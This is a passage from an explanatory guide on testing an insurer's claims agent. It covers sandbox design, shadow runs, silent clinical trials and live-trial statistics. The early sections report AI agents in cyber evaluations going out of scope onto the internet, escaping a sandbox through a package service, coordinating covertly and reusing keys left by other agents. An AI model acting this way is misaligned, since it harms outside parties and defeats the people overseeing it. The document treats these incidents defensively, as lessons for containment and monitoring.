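No agent broke out of the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems, but the sandbox left the agents connected to systems outside AISI. Testers naturally think first about protecting their own network, and a design that does this well can still leave outsiders exposed.

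The instructions had gaps too. AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but according to OpenAI it didn't explain what use of the open internet was allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended limits. An agent that keeps looking after that will look outside those limits. This doesn't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

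AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July and the alarm came on 28 July. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself, so the alarm came from general security monitoring, which picked up unusual outgoing traffic.

The incident also made the models harder to compare. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access key that another developer's model had left in public. Comparing models assumes that each run is a fresh attempt, and these weren't. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but some of that difference could come from what earlier agents had left behind. This is why the insurer's table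 includes a boundary between runs. If one run of the claims agent can read another's notes, a mistake on one claim can spread to a hundred, and the usual margins of error will be too small.

### Isolation that failed

Unlike in both of these cases, the sandbox in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was supposed to be closed, and the agents broke out of it. Diario TI reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages to the test environment. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* adds that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack over several days. The Business Times reported that METR and Redwood Research investigated separately and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. METR had access to only some of OpenAI's data.

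Trying to open an outside web page from the sandbox might not have revealed this problem, because the direct route was closed and the weakness was in a helper service the agents were allowed to use. Every such service is a possible exit, so the insurer should have as few as possible and load the software the agent needs before the run starts. It should also put a second barrier behind each service. For example, if the package store can reach only a few fixed addresses, an agent that takes control of it still can't reach any others.

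Testers can also attack their own sandbox before running tests in it. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the kind of container that normally holds them. In July, it described using advanced models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Neither method can prove a sandbox is secure, because a later model may find a flaw that an earlier one missed.

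A claims agent is less likely than a hacking agent to look for a way out of the test environment, since nobody asks it to break into anything. But its underlying general-purpose model may well have the skills to get out, and Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The insurer shouldn't rely on the agent's assigned task to keep it contained.

### Before a run

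The insurer should begin by writing down which systems the agent may use, what it may do with each, and what is off limits. It should put the same wording in the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but hasn't tested this. A written limit can't block access, but it takes only a few minutes to write.

The connection check comes next. It has to run on the machine that the agent will use, with the final settings, and try every kind of route, including web pages, email, software downloads and helper services. If anything outside the sandbox responds, the test shouldn't start. The insurer can then use the result, rather than the supplier's promises, to tell the agent what internet access it has. The check would have exposed the mismatch in Irregular's environment before any model started work.

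The name check also needs repeating, because a name that was free when the engineers chose it may be taken by the time of the test. Irregular now recommends checking again before each run.

Someone should also complete the task by its intended route. AISI is adding such checks after its faulty prompts. The insurer would settle a few claims by hand inside the sandbox. If the simulated policy system returns an error for every policy older than ten years, the agent will be stuck on those claims and may try another route.

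All of this belongs in a configuration record, which is a dated description of exactly how a test was set up. It should include:

- the version of the agent, its full instructions and the tools it can use
- the network rules and the results of the connection check
- the accounts and keys that the insurer issued, and when they expire
- the invented names, with the date of the last check
- any safeguards that the testers switched off, and who approved this
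- the conditions for stopping, and whom to notify if something gets out

The insurer and the vendor should both sign it before the first run. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each test's set-up and assumptions. OpenAI is also reviewing how it and its outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring and notification. The section on developers and evaluators covers who pays the evaluator and how independent the evaluator is.

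A good record also makes later searches easier. Anthropic used AI agents to search for past runs that could have had internet access, but the agents missed some. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, along with a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. With a reliable record of every run's network settings, Anthropic could have looked up the relevant runs directly.

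### During a run

A real-time monitor can stop an action that a log would only record afterwards. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks while it put the safeguards in place.

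Such monitoring is hard in hacking tests because the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. Irregular found that existing tools flag most legitimate activity, while real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Over 10,000 runs, a monitor that caught every real escape but raised a false alarm in 1% of normal runs would produce about 100 false alarms for one real escape. Staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

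METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that in many cases agents work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The insurer has an easier job because its agent has no legitimate reason to contact anything outside a short list of simulated services. Any attempt to connect elsewhere can trigger an alarm, without anyone having to judge what the agent is trying to achieve. The insurer can test the alarm by planting a forbidden connection in a practice run and checking whether someone responds.

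The insurer should write its stop conditions in advance, since people under time pressure tend to find reasons to continue. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its assessments, so an interrupted run can be a real inconvenience. For the claims agent, the run should stop if the agent:

- tries to reach a system outside the list
- uses a password or key that the insurer didn't issue for the test
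- tries to contact a real person
- writes in its reasoning that a customer or system may be real

Opus 4.7 wrote something of this last kind in all four of its runs and carried on each time. A monitor reading that reasoning could have ended the runs. It can't be the only protection, though, because a model may act without first writing anything the monitor can use. A volume limit would probably have caught the research model, since 9,000 targets is a lot to scan in an exercise with one intended destination.

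Stopping a single run may not be enough, because any other runs that share its settings have the same fault and may be using what the stopped run left behind. AISI stopped all the related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

### After a run

The testers should cancel the test credentials, compare the network log with the permitted list, and look for anything the agent left outside the test environment, such as accounts or files. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, to remove such leftovers and notify the people its agents had contacted.

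Evaluators also need to search the transcripts, because a small random sample is very likely to miss rare failures. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of its 141,006 transcripts at random, each of the six bad runs would have had a 0.71% chance of being in the sample. The chance of including at least one would have been about 1 − (1 − 0.0071)⁶, or 4%. A 50% chance would have required reading about 15,400 transcripts, and a 95% chance about 55,000. At ten minutes each, reading 55,000 would take more than 9,000 hours. Checking every network log for outside connections is far quicker and doesn't depend on sampling.

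A series of clean test runs is weaker evidence of isolation than it looks. If each run has a probability p of reaching a real system, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Excluding a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and excluding one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

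Irregular typically runs at least several thousand simulations before a model's release. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, 3,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of producing no failures. If the insurer processes 2,000 claims in its sandbox without an escape, the escape rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about three escapes in the next 2,000 claims.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 clean runs. A bigger problem is that the runs are not independent. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one scenario with one unlucky name, and no number of clean runs in other scenarios would have revealed it. A new version of the agent also needs a new count, since it may try things the old one never did.

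Counting clean runs is therefore a poor way to confirm that a sandbox is closed. A direct check can find an open connection in minutes, before any agent can use it. Counting is more useful for detecting what the direct checks missed.

### Whether a test needs the internet

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may fail at something it could do for an attacker. The test would then make the model look safer than it is, and the developer might release it with too few safeguards, which could harm the same public that isolation is meant to protect.

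The argument supports giving agents access to particular things, but it's a much weaker case for an open connection. An agent that needs to download tools can use a prepared collection, and testers can simulate parts of the internet. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had seen a real attempt at that kind of attack in July, and the simulations let it study the behaviour without involving real maintainers. Still, simulation can't replace every test with real access.

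AISI still allows internet access in its tests, but testers now have to justify it for each evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed the design of both the tests and their environments. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it did this work with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was now able to resume most of its testing. AISI describes this as a first phase, and it's too early to know how well the new controls will work.

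Diario TI outlines a similar compromise in which testers begin with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to closely monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions.

The insurer can stay at the first of these stages for nearly everything. Its agent may need weather records to confirm a storm, or a price list to check a repair bill, and saved copies of both will work in a sandbox. Saved copies also ensure that every version of the agent sees the same information. But they can't reproduce the disorder of the real policy system, where records are half-finished and files change while someone is reading them. To measure how the agent copes with that, the insurer has to let it read live claims while keeping everything it writes inside the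 test environment.

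## Running the system in the background without using its output

During a shadow run, the handlers keep settling this month's claims while the agent decides what it would do with each one. The insurer stores the agent's decisions where nobody who works on claims can see them.

### Setting up a shadow run

The agent's version has to stay frozen here too, or the insurer will be averaging the results of several different agents. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a testing path for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs, also calls for a locked model at this stage. Besides accuracy, it recommends recording measures such as missing data, response times, results for subgroups and how often the model can't properly assess a patient.

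The agent needs its copy of each file before the handler starts work, because a copy that arrives an hour late may already include the handler's note that the policy excludes the claim. The insurer should keep every copy and record when it was made.

The agent should have a read-only account, and anything it tries to send, pay or save should go to the sandbox's simulated services. Even reading can interfere with the work, because some record systems lock an open file or mark it as reviewed. The insurer can check for this with a dummy claim. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* sets a suitable standard for shadow running: no output enters the medical record or influences a decision.

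Supervisors shouldn't see the output either. A supervisor who knows which claims the agent would refuse may pass them to the most experienced handler, and the comparison will then overstate how well the staff normally perform.

The insurer has to write down the scoring rule before the first claim arrives. The rule should define a disagreement (for example, one side pays and the other refuses, or their amounts differ by more than £100) and specify how many agreed claims the experts will check, when the run ends and what result would justify the next stage. It should also cover claims that the agent fails to answer. If the agent times out on 60 difficult files and the insurer leaves them out, the agent's error rate will look too low.

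The experts who adjudicate should receive the disputed claims and a random sample of the agreed ones in a single shuffled pile, with both decisions removed.

### Scoring 2,000 claims

Suppose the agent shadows a full month of 2,000 claims and disagrees with the handlers on 100. The experts find that the handler alone was right on 58 of these, the agent alone on 38, and neither on 4. They also audit 200 of the 1,900 agreed claims and find 4 wrong. At that 2% rate, 38 of the 1,900 would be wrong.

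| Claims | Number | Agent's errors | Handlers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, only the handler right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Disagreed, only the agent right | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Disagreed, neither right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed, both wrong (estimated from the audit) | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Total errors | | 100 | 80 |
| Error rate on 2,000 claims | | 5% | 4% |

The agent is one percentage point worse than the handlers, which would cost the insurer £18,000 a month. If the insurer had assumed the handlers were always right instead of using experts, it would have counted all 100 disagreements as the agent's errors. The gap would have appeared to be five points, or £90,000 a month, even though the agent was right and the handler wrong in 38 of those disagreements.

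Only the disputed claims affect the size of the gap, because a shared mistake adds one error to each side. The gap's standard error is √(58 + 38 − 20²/2,000)/2,000, or about 0.49 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from almost zero to about two points. A second month with the same pattern would narrow this range to roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points.

Without the audit, the agent would appear to get 3.1% wrong and the handlers 2.1%, and both figures would be too low. But the audit's sample of 200 is small. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%, which puts the agent's overall error rate between about 4% and 8%. The insurer needs a larger audit if it wants precise error rates as well as the gap between the agent and the handlers.

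Even so, comparing the two this way saves expert time. At 20 minutes a claim, reading 300 claims takes one expert 100 hours, while reading all 2,000 would take nearly 670.

### When the hidden output leaks

If handlers find out what the agent decided, their decisions will probably drift towards the agent's. The insurer might see disagreements fall from 100 a month to 60, even though the agent is frozen and the mix of claims hasn't changed. Handlers may also start citing the same policy clauses as the agent. Neither sign is conclusive, since the handlers might have improved for some other reason.

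A better check is to pick half the claims at random and have the agent process them from the stored copy of the file only after the handler has decided. The agent's output can't leak to the handlers in that half. Suppose handlers disagree with the agent on 5% of these claims, but on only 3% of those it processed beforehand. With 1,000 claims in each half, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap in the opposite direction would suggest that the handlers' decisions are leaking into the agent's copies.

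Leaks also hide the agent's mistakes. When a handler copies one of the agent's wrong refusals, the claim moves from the disputed group, where experts read every claim, to the agreed group, where they read about one in ten.

### How hospitals run silent trials

Medicine has the most published experience with shadow running, and one case shows why it is worth doing even after a model performs well on past data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant has a blocked kidney. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with the condition above one without it, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate silent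 datasets.

Hospitals vary widely in how they run these trials. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced AI to predict which adult patients would deteriorate, and found that 71% reported a silent or other prospective evaluation. The silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. The groups used many different measures, and only two reported the model's performance on the same measures before and after its introduction.

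*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion, citing a finding by Tikhomirov and colleagues that researchers describe and report silent trials inconsistently and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. So if a vendor says its agent has passed a shadow run, the insurer should ask how long the run lasted, who decided the right answers and when they fixed the scoring rule.

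### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, used shadow running to create a comparison group for AI Consult, a tool that other staff were already using. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool. AI Consult sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can reject the advice.

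Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, it ran unseen and logged the signals it would have shown. The study compared 20,589 visits by the 57 clinicians with access and 18,990 visits by the 49 without.

At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them. Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Without the alerts hidden from the second group, Penda couldn't have ruled out that the patients had changed or that the tool had started issuing fewer red alerts.

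A panel of 108 physicians also rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. But the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. The study found no clear benefit for patients. After about a week, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

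When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of the physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that score well with a language model. An insurer could run into the same problem if it used a model related to the agent as its adjudicator.

The separation seems to have held fairly well, but perhaps not perfectly. The rate of unresolved red alerts stayed flat in the comparison group, which is evidence against drift towards the hidden output. However, the typical note in that group grew from about 400 to 490 characters during the study, and one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. Better note-writing could have spread through ordinary conversation, which would make the two groups more alike and the tool's measured effect smaller.

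Hidden output can also contain a warning that somebody needed. In three of the five safety reports from the comparison group, the tool had logged red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of the patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. A visible alert might not have prevented the death, since clinicians often ignored the alerts they could see. But anyone planning a shadow run should decide beforehand which outputs are too serious to keep hidden. If the claims agent notes that a customer's ceiling may collapse, for example, a named person outside the claims team could pass on the warning and mark the claim for separate analysis.

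*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The trial randomised 103 Penda clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is also consistent with no effect. The raw and adjusted figures may point in different directions because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

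This time, the researchers disabled the tool in the comparison group and don't report running it in the background, so they had no hidden alerts to compare with the visible ones. A configuration error also briefly gave some comparison clinicians access to the tool, which affected 45 visits before staff fixed it.

The trial also shows that the quality of advice is a poor guide to whether clinicians will follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. A shadow run could have produced the expert ratings, but it could not have shown how often clinicians followed the advice.

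### Why operational logs are not test results

An insurer may need a shadow run even if it already records complaints, reopened claims and staff corrections. Those records help it spot trouble, but they rarely allow a fair comparison. A complaints log contains many wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful payments, because customers seldom complain about receiving too much. An agent that paid every claim in full would therefore draw few complaints, even though it would lose the insurer a lot of money.

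Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using the example of self-driving cars. California has required companies to report disengagements, which are times when a test car leaves automated mode. But each company picks its own roads and testing strategy, so a low rate may reflect easy driving rather than a better car. US federal crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven. An analysis of Waymo's cars did use mileage, covering 7.14 million miles, but it relied on data Waymo controlled.

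The insurer's logs can fail in all of these ways. If the agent receives the simple claims, it will have fewer reopened files. If it handles a tenth as many claims as the staff, it should have about a tenth as many complaints, so raw counts are not a useful comparison. The vendor may also decide which of the agent's actions the software records as errors.

Penda could use its figure for unresolved red alerts to track whether staff were acting on the alerts, but not to measure how often they treated patients correctly. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, but also in 34% of those that ended in green. For the choice of medical tests, the colour made no clear difference.

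Lin and colleagues propose starting with the claim the organisation wants to make, then specifying the outcome, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the conditions, and how staff will record it. They argue for this approach but don't test it. They also point out that some information can't be recovered later. For example, if the insurer doesn't keep the file as it stood when the handler decided, nobody can score that insurance claim fairly afterwards.

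### Outcomes for decisions nobody took

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes scoring a shadow run by comparing its hidden output with either observed outcomes or another standard suited to the task. The insurer's adjudicators provide the second kind of standard. They can read the policy and decide whether it covers a leak, regardless of what the handler did. But they can't know whether a refused customer would have appealed, or what the appeal would have cost.

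This is the selective labels problem from the bail example. The agent and the handler agreed on 1,900 claims, so the recorded outcomes of those claims are a reasonable guide to what would have happened if the agent had made the decisions. Replacing the handler would have changed something only on the 100 claims where they disagreed, and for those the record shows only what followed the handler's decisions.

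*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials alongside off-policy evaluation, which uses existing records to estimate what a different way of deciding would have achieved. One simple method is the inverse-propensity estimate. It keeps the claims where the recorded decision matches the agent's, then gives extra weight to those where such a decision was unusual:

V = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ/pᵢ) × yᵢ

- V is the estimated average outcome if the agent had decided every claim.
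- n is the number of recorded claims, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- mᵢ is 1 if the agent's decision on claim i matches the recorded one, and 0 if it doesn't.
- pᵢ is the probability, given what was in the file, that the insurer would take the decision it took on claim i.
- yᵢ is the recorded outcome of claim i, such as its total cost in pounds.

Suppose the insurer had 100 claims for burst pipes, chose 20 at random for a home inspection and paid the other 80 from the documents. The agent would have inspected 50. The insurer's decision should match the agent's on about 10 of the inspected claims, each with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and on about 40 of the other 80, each with a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the matching claims cost £900 on average with an inspection and £1,000 without, the estimate is (10 × 5 × £900 + 40 × 1.25 × £1,000)/100, or £950 a claim.

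The method works here because the insurer chose at random and knows the probabilities. Handlers normally use their judgement, so someone has to estimate pᵢ from the files. If a handler refuses a claim because the customer sounded evasive on the phone, and the file doesn't mention this, the refused claims will differ from the paid ones in a way the weights can't correct.

It also fails if the agent would do something that staff never do. Suppose handlers never pay a claim without a receipt, but the agent sometimes would. No recorded decision can match those payments, so those claims add £0 to the total and the agent looks cheaper than it is. The insurer can check for this by averaging mᵢ/pᵢ over all claims. The result should be close to 1, and an average of 0.8 suggests about a fifth of claims have no usable match.

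Rare decisions can make the estimate unreliable even when some matches exist. A decision the insurer makes once in 100 similar claims gets a weight of 100, so one unusually expensive case can dominate the estimate. The insurer can avoid very small probabilities by randomizing some decisions (see the section on limited live trials).

### When the agent leaves the recorded path

A claim often takes many steps, and the agent only has to differ from the handler once to reach a situation that the records don't cover. For example, if it makes a request that the handler never made, the records contain no reply, as with replayed conversations. If the agent chooses the same next step as the handler 90% of the time, and each choice is independent, it will still be on the recorded path in about 35% of claims after ten steps and 12% after twenty.

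The inverse-propensity estimate also gets worse, because pᵢ becomes the product of the probabilities at every step. With ten steps at 0.5 each, pᵢ is about 1 in 1,000, so each matching claim counts as about 1,000 claims.

A version of this problem also affects tools that only give advice. When a Penda clinician changed a decision after an alert, AI Consult checked the new decision. In the comparison group nobody saw the alerts, so the hidden tool never checked the changes its advice might have prompted.

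The insurer can still measure a good deal by returning the agent to the recorded path before each step. It shows the agent everything the handler had at that point, asks for the next action and has the experts judge it. However, this doesn't test how the agent handles its own mistakes. If the agent asks for the wrong document at step two, the insurer gives it the right one at step three and doesn't learn whether the agent would have noticed the error. To find out, the insurer has to let the agent send the request and see what the customer sends back.

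## Letting the system act on real cases at limited cost

Suppose the vendor improves the claims agent, and the new version matches the handlers' 4% error rate in a second shadow run. Once the insurer has the consent and approval covered in the section on legal limits, it can run a limited live trial. In the trial, the agent settles some real claims and deals with the customers itself, while handlers settle comparable claims.

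A small pilot should come before the trial. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening*, describe a pilot as a way to find out whether a system is workable and what obstacles it faces. The organisers can make changes during the pilot, which helps them fix problems but makes the data a poor basis for judging effectiveness. The insurer could let the agent settle 50 claims under close supervision, fix any faults, freeze the version and exclude those 50 claims from the trial's results.

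### Assigning the claims

The insurer should assign whole households at random, so that a customer with two claims doesn't deal with the agent on one and a handler on the other. A computer should make the draw after checking each claim against a fixed eligibility rule. If handlers could see the next assignment, they might hold some claims back (see the section on workers).

If a tool advises handlers, the insurer would have to randomise handlers instead of claims, as Penda Health did with its clinicians. Handlers learn from the tool's advice and apply what they learn to claims where they don't have it. One handler's claims also tend to resemble each other, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per handler and ρ measures how alike those claims are. With 100 claims per handler and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98.

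The comparison group also has to work under normal conditions. If the agent takes half the claims and all the handlers keep working on the rest, they have twice as long for each file and will probably make fewer mistakes than usual. The insurer could move some handlers to other work during the test.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a trial of this kind in online sales, which randomised visitors on 100 websites over 153 days. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, 10% of visitors got no agent, 30% got a person, and the rest were split evenly between two AI sales agents. Both AI agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and instructions, so any difference in their results should come from the underlying model. The comparison with human chat included only visitors who first arrived during staffed hours. This restriction doesn't bias the comparison, because visitors were assigned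 after they arrived, so the assignment couldn't affect their arrival time.

### The outcome and the number of claims

Wilder and Zhou recommend publishing the sample size, outcomes and method of analysis before collecting data. The insurer's main outcome could be whether adjudicators find a serious error in the final settlement. Appeals, delays and staff time can be secondary outcomes. Choosing the main outcome in advance matters because testing five independent outcomes, each at the 5% level, gives a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false alarm.

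As in a shadow run, the plan also has to cover difficult claims that the agent passes to handlers. Every claim should count in the group the computer assigned it to, no matter who finished it.

For two groups of equal size, the number of claims needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. For error rates of 4% and 6%, n is about 1,860. If the agent really gets 6% wrong, it will make about 37 more serious errors than the handlers would have, costing £33,500.

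| Agent's true error rate, against 4% for handlers | Claims per group | Time at 2,000 claims a month | Extra errors | Cost of extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,740 | Nearly 7 months | 67 | £60,700 |
| 6% | 1,860 | Nearly 2 months | 37 | £33,500 |
| 8% | 550 | Under 3 weeks | 22 | £19,800 |

Halving the difference a test must detect halves the harm per claim but roughly quadruples the number of claims needed, so the total cost of errors roughly doubles. Adjudication may cost more than the errors. Adjudicating 3,720 claims at 20 minutes each takes 1,240 hours, or £37,200 at an assumed £30 an hour.

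Giving the agent a smaller share of the claims reduces the harm but lengthens the trial. If the agent gets a fifth of the claims, it must process about 1,300 and the handlers about 5,200. The extra errors would cost about £23,000, but the trial would take more than three months.

A result of "no significant difference" would not show that the agent is as good as the staff. If both groups of 1,860 have a 4% error rate, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.3 points, so the agent could be costing up to £23,000 a month. Estimates for smaller categories are even less precise. With 465 complicated claims in each group, the smallest increase the trial could reliably detect is from a 10% error rate to about 16%.

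### Limiting the losses

The average serious error costs £900, but wrongly paying for a burnt-out house could cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. The insurer might therefore limit the trial to claims under £5,000. It has to apply this limit to both groups, before it assigns claims to them. If a claim assigned to the agent later grows beyond the limit, a handler takes over, but the claim still counts in the agent's group.

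The agent needs a daily limit as well as a limit per claim, because software can repeat a mistake quickly. It would receive about 50 claims per working day, so a fault that made it pay £5,000 on each would cost £250,000 before the next morning. Setting the daily limit slightly above the normal total would prevent most of that loss.

The insurer also needs to cap losses across the whole trial. For example, it could stop the trial if the agent's group has 40 serious errors more than the handlers' group, a difference worth £36,000. If the agent and the handlers are equally good, the chance of ever reaching that gap in 1,860 claims each is less than 1 in 1,000. An agent with a 10% error rate would reach it after about 670 claims. Letting that agent continue to the end of the trial would cost about £100,000 in extra errors.

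This works only if the experts keep up with checking the agent's claims. An agent with a 10% error rate makes six extra errors in every 100 claims, so a backlog of 500 unchecked claims could contain 30 extra errors. The insurer can pause new assignments whenever more than 100 of the agent's claims are waiting for a check.

A person should approve the agent's decision before any action that is hard to undo. Bank transfers are difficult to recover, and a customer who is refused may give up or borrow money for the repairs. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), two PhD students tried an email agent for organising academic events. Each student spent more than two hours in simulation, then used the agent on real emails for 4 to 12 days, with every action requiring their approval.

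However, approval changes what the trial measures. Suppose the agent proposes 110 wrong settlements in 1,860 claims and the approvers catch 36. The other 74 reach customers, which gives an error rate of 4%, the same as the handlers'. Without the approvers, the agent's error rate would have been nearly 6%. The insurer should save each proposal before anyone reviews it and report both rates, along with the time spent on approvals.

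If the insurer later wants to stop requiring approval for some claims, it needs evidence about those claims. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a pilot that ends after a fixed number of expert checks, whether the answers are right or wrong. The organisation then picks the rule that releases the most answers without a check while keeping their error rate below a set limit. With a 4% limit, a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a rule and 500 checked answers, a single rule could pass with at most 12 errors. Testing several rules at once requires a stricter standard.

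### Stopping early

Some events, such as a payment to an invented bank account, should stop the trial regardless of the overall results. Stopping because the agent seems worse is more complicated, since managers will want to check the results as they come in.

If the agent and the handlers are equally good, one look at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of trials. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. Five looks at entirely fresh data would raise the rate to 23%. In a trial, each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so their results are correlated and the rate rises less. With five evenly spaced looks it is about 14%, still almost three times what the managers think they are accepting.

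A group sequential design corrects this by setting a threshold stricter than 5% at each planned look, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time, about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a much stricter threshold, about 0.0005%, and relaxes it to 4.1% by the last look.

The choice affects how soon customers are protected. If the handlers' error rate is 4% at the first look, Pocock's method would stop the trial at an agent error rate of about 8%, and O'Brien–Fleming at about 13%. But if the trial runs to the end, Pocock's method needs about 2,290 claims per group to keep 80% power, while O'Brien–Fleming needs about 1,910. The earlier protection seems worth the 380 extra claims per group when the errors fall on policyholders. The insurer could also use Pocock's thresholds to stop the trial for harm and require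 stronger evidence before declaring the agent better.

These thresholds apply when results are checked on a planned schedule. If managers have a live dashboard, they need a method that stays valid however often they check, though its margins are wider. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows either such a method or fixed stop thresholds, and advises against repeatedly checking an interval designed to be checked once. It also recommends declaring the exposure limits, permitted tools, stop rules and rollback authority in advance.

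A named person whose pay doesn't depend on the project should have the authority to roll back the agent, and should have a deputy. Any handler should be able to pause a single claim, and the vendor should be able to halt the agent but not restart it. They should rehearse a stop before the first real claim. The insurer must also keep enough handlers to take back about 1,000 claims a month, because the named person can't realistically stop the agent if those handlers have already been let go.

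### Ending on a set date

The agent's access should expire automatically on the last day of the trial. Otherwise, the trial can continue by default and turn into operational use without approval. Handlers take over any claims still open, and the insurer waits for late appeals before analysing the results, giving the agent no new claims in the meantime. An extension needs a new plan and a new decision, even if the early figures look good.

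Some tests are set up in a way that makes them hard to stop early. Kapoor and colleagues report that Andon Labs has given a Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop, with instructions to run it profitably and hire employees. Stopping early would leave the testers with the rest of the lease and affect the shop's employees.

### Project Vend

The earlier office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic and Andon Labs had limits on what the agent could do, but no control group. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop's first phase lasted about a month in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

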